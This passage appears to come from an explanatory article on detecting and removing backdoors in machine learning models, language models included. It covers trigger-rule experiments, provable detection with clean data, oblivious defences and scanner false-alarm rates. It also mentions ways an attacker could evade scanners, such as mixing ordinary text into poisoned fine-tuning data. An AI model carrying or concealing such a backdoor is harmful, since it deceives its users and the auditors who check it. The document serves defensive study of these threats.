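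Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the rule on new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule used the remainder of a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Under this rule, both sides' models had about 50% accuracy, chance level, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

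But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which auditors usually don't have. Kaneko also tried to get these examples from the backdoored model with an existing trigger-search method, guided by the exact harmful response. This worked well when the trigger was one or two fixed strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who use a secret key to optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

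The cryptographic guarantees therefore don't apply to ordinary poisoning, but the argument about the cat hats does, because it doesn't assume limited computing power. An attacker can also make a trace harder to find without cryptography, for instance by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data.

### When a defender can win

A defender with the right extra information can get guarantees too. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has a version of the dataset known to be clean. The defender trains one model on the clean version and another on the suspect version. For each input, the defender works out which labels are plausible under each model and flags the input if the two sets share no labels.

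They prove that a sufficiently effective attack must cause such disagreements. In a test with a subtle attack on CIFAR-10, the method missed 9% of poisoned inputs and flagged 3% of clean ones. This is consistent with the hat argument because the method uses a clean dataset, which is outside information that the auditor lacked there. Their definition of an effective attack depends on how the method scores labels, so some harmful attacks may not meet it.

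*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who only has to decide whether a given input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model in any way, as long as the changed model gives a different answer from the original on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender repeatedly trains new models on small samples of ordinary inputs, labelled by the suspect model, and takes a vote of their answers on the suspicious input. Small samples rarely include an input affected by the backdoor, so the vote usually gives the original model's answer. The defender flags the input if the suspect model disagrees with the vote.

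With unlimited computing power, the best achievable failure rate is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. For a network with billions of weights, the VC dimension may be in the billions or more, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely rare triggers. A secret phrase might be rare enough, but repeatedly retraining a large model would be impractical.

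A defender with limited computing power can still win if models of that type are efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of polynomial size.

The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose every allowed model outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both models after learning the trigger, the original could output 1 on the trigger and the backdoored version could output 1 on a different input. In either case, the defender would receive a model that outputs 1 on one random input, and couldn't tell whether it was the original or the backdoored version.

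A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. (The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so x + u and y − u look random.) All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over 101 attempts is wrong only about 1% of the time.

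They prove that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. This works even if the backdoor is undetectable, because the proof makes an assumption about the task, not the model. But nobody knows of such a function for the correct answers to arbitrary chatbot questions. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved for the image and language models in IARPA's programme.

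### Ordinary tampering and false alarms

Pichler and colleagues prove that every test fails against some attack, but this doesn't imply that a single attack defeats every test. An attacker who knows which scanner an auditor uses may be able to design around it. Someone who copies a standard attack, or who poisons data without knowing how it will be checked, probably won't design around it. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can work in specific situations, as it has with spectral signatures and Microsoft's trigger scanner.

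A scanner that works well in experiments can still give mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose it detects 95% of tampered models, wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and checks 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is tampered with:

- Of the 100 tampered models, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 clean models, it flags 999.

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 9%. That share would be 49% if one model in 100 were tampered with, and 91% if one in ten were. Nobody knows what share of public models has been tampered with.

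If one in 1,000 models is backdoored, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to scan more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all the defences they reviewed had reported results only for backdoored models, so their false positive rates were unknown.

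A second test with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's, because about 90% of the models flagged by both would then be tampered with. But if both tests react to the same natural Trojans, they will flag many of the same clean models, and the second test will add little.

A model that passes the first scan has about a one in 20,000 chance of having been tampered with, assuming the scanner catches 95% of attacks. If attackers have learned to evade the scanner, so that it flags only 1% of tampered models, the same rate as for clean ones, the chance remains one in 1,000 whether the model passes or not.
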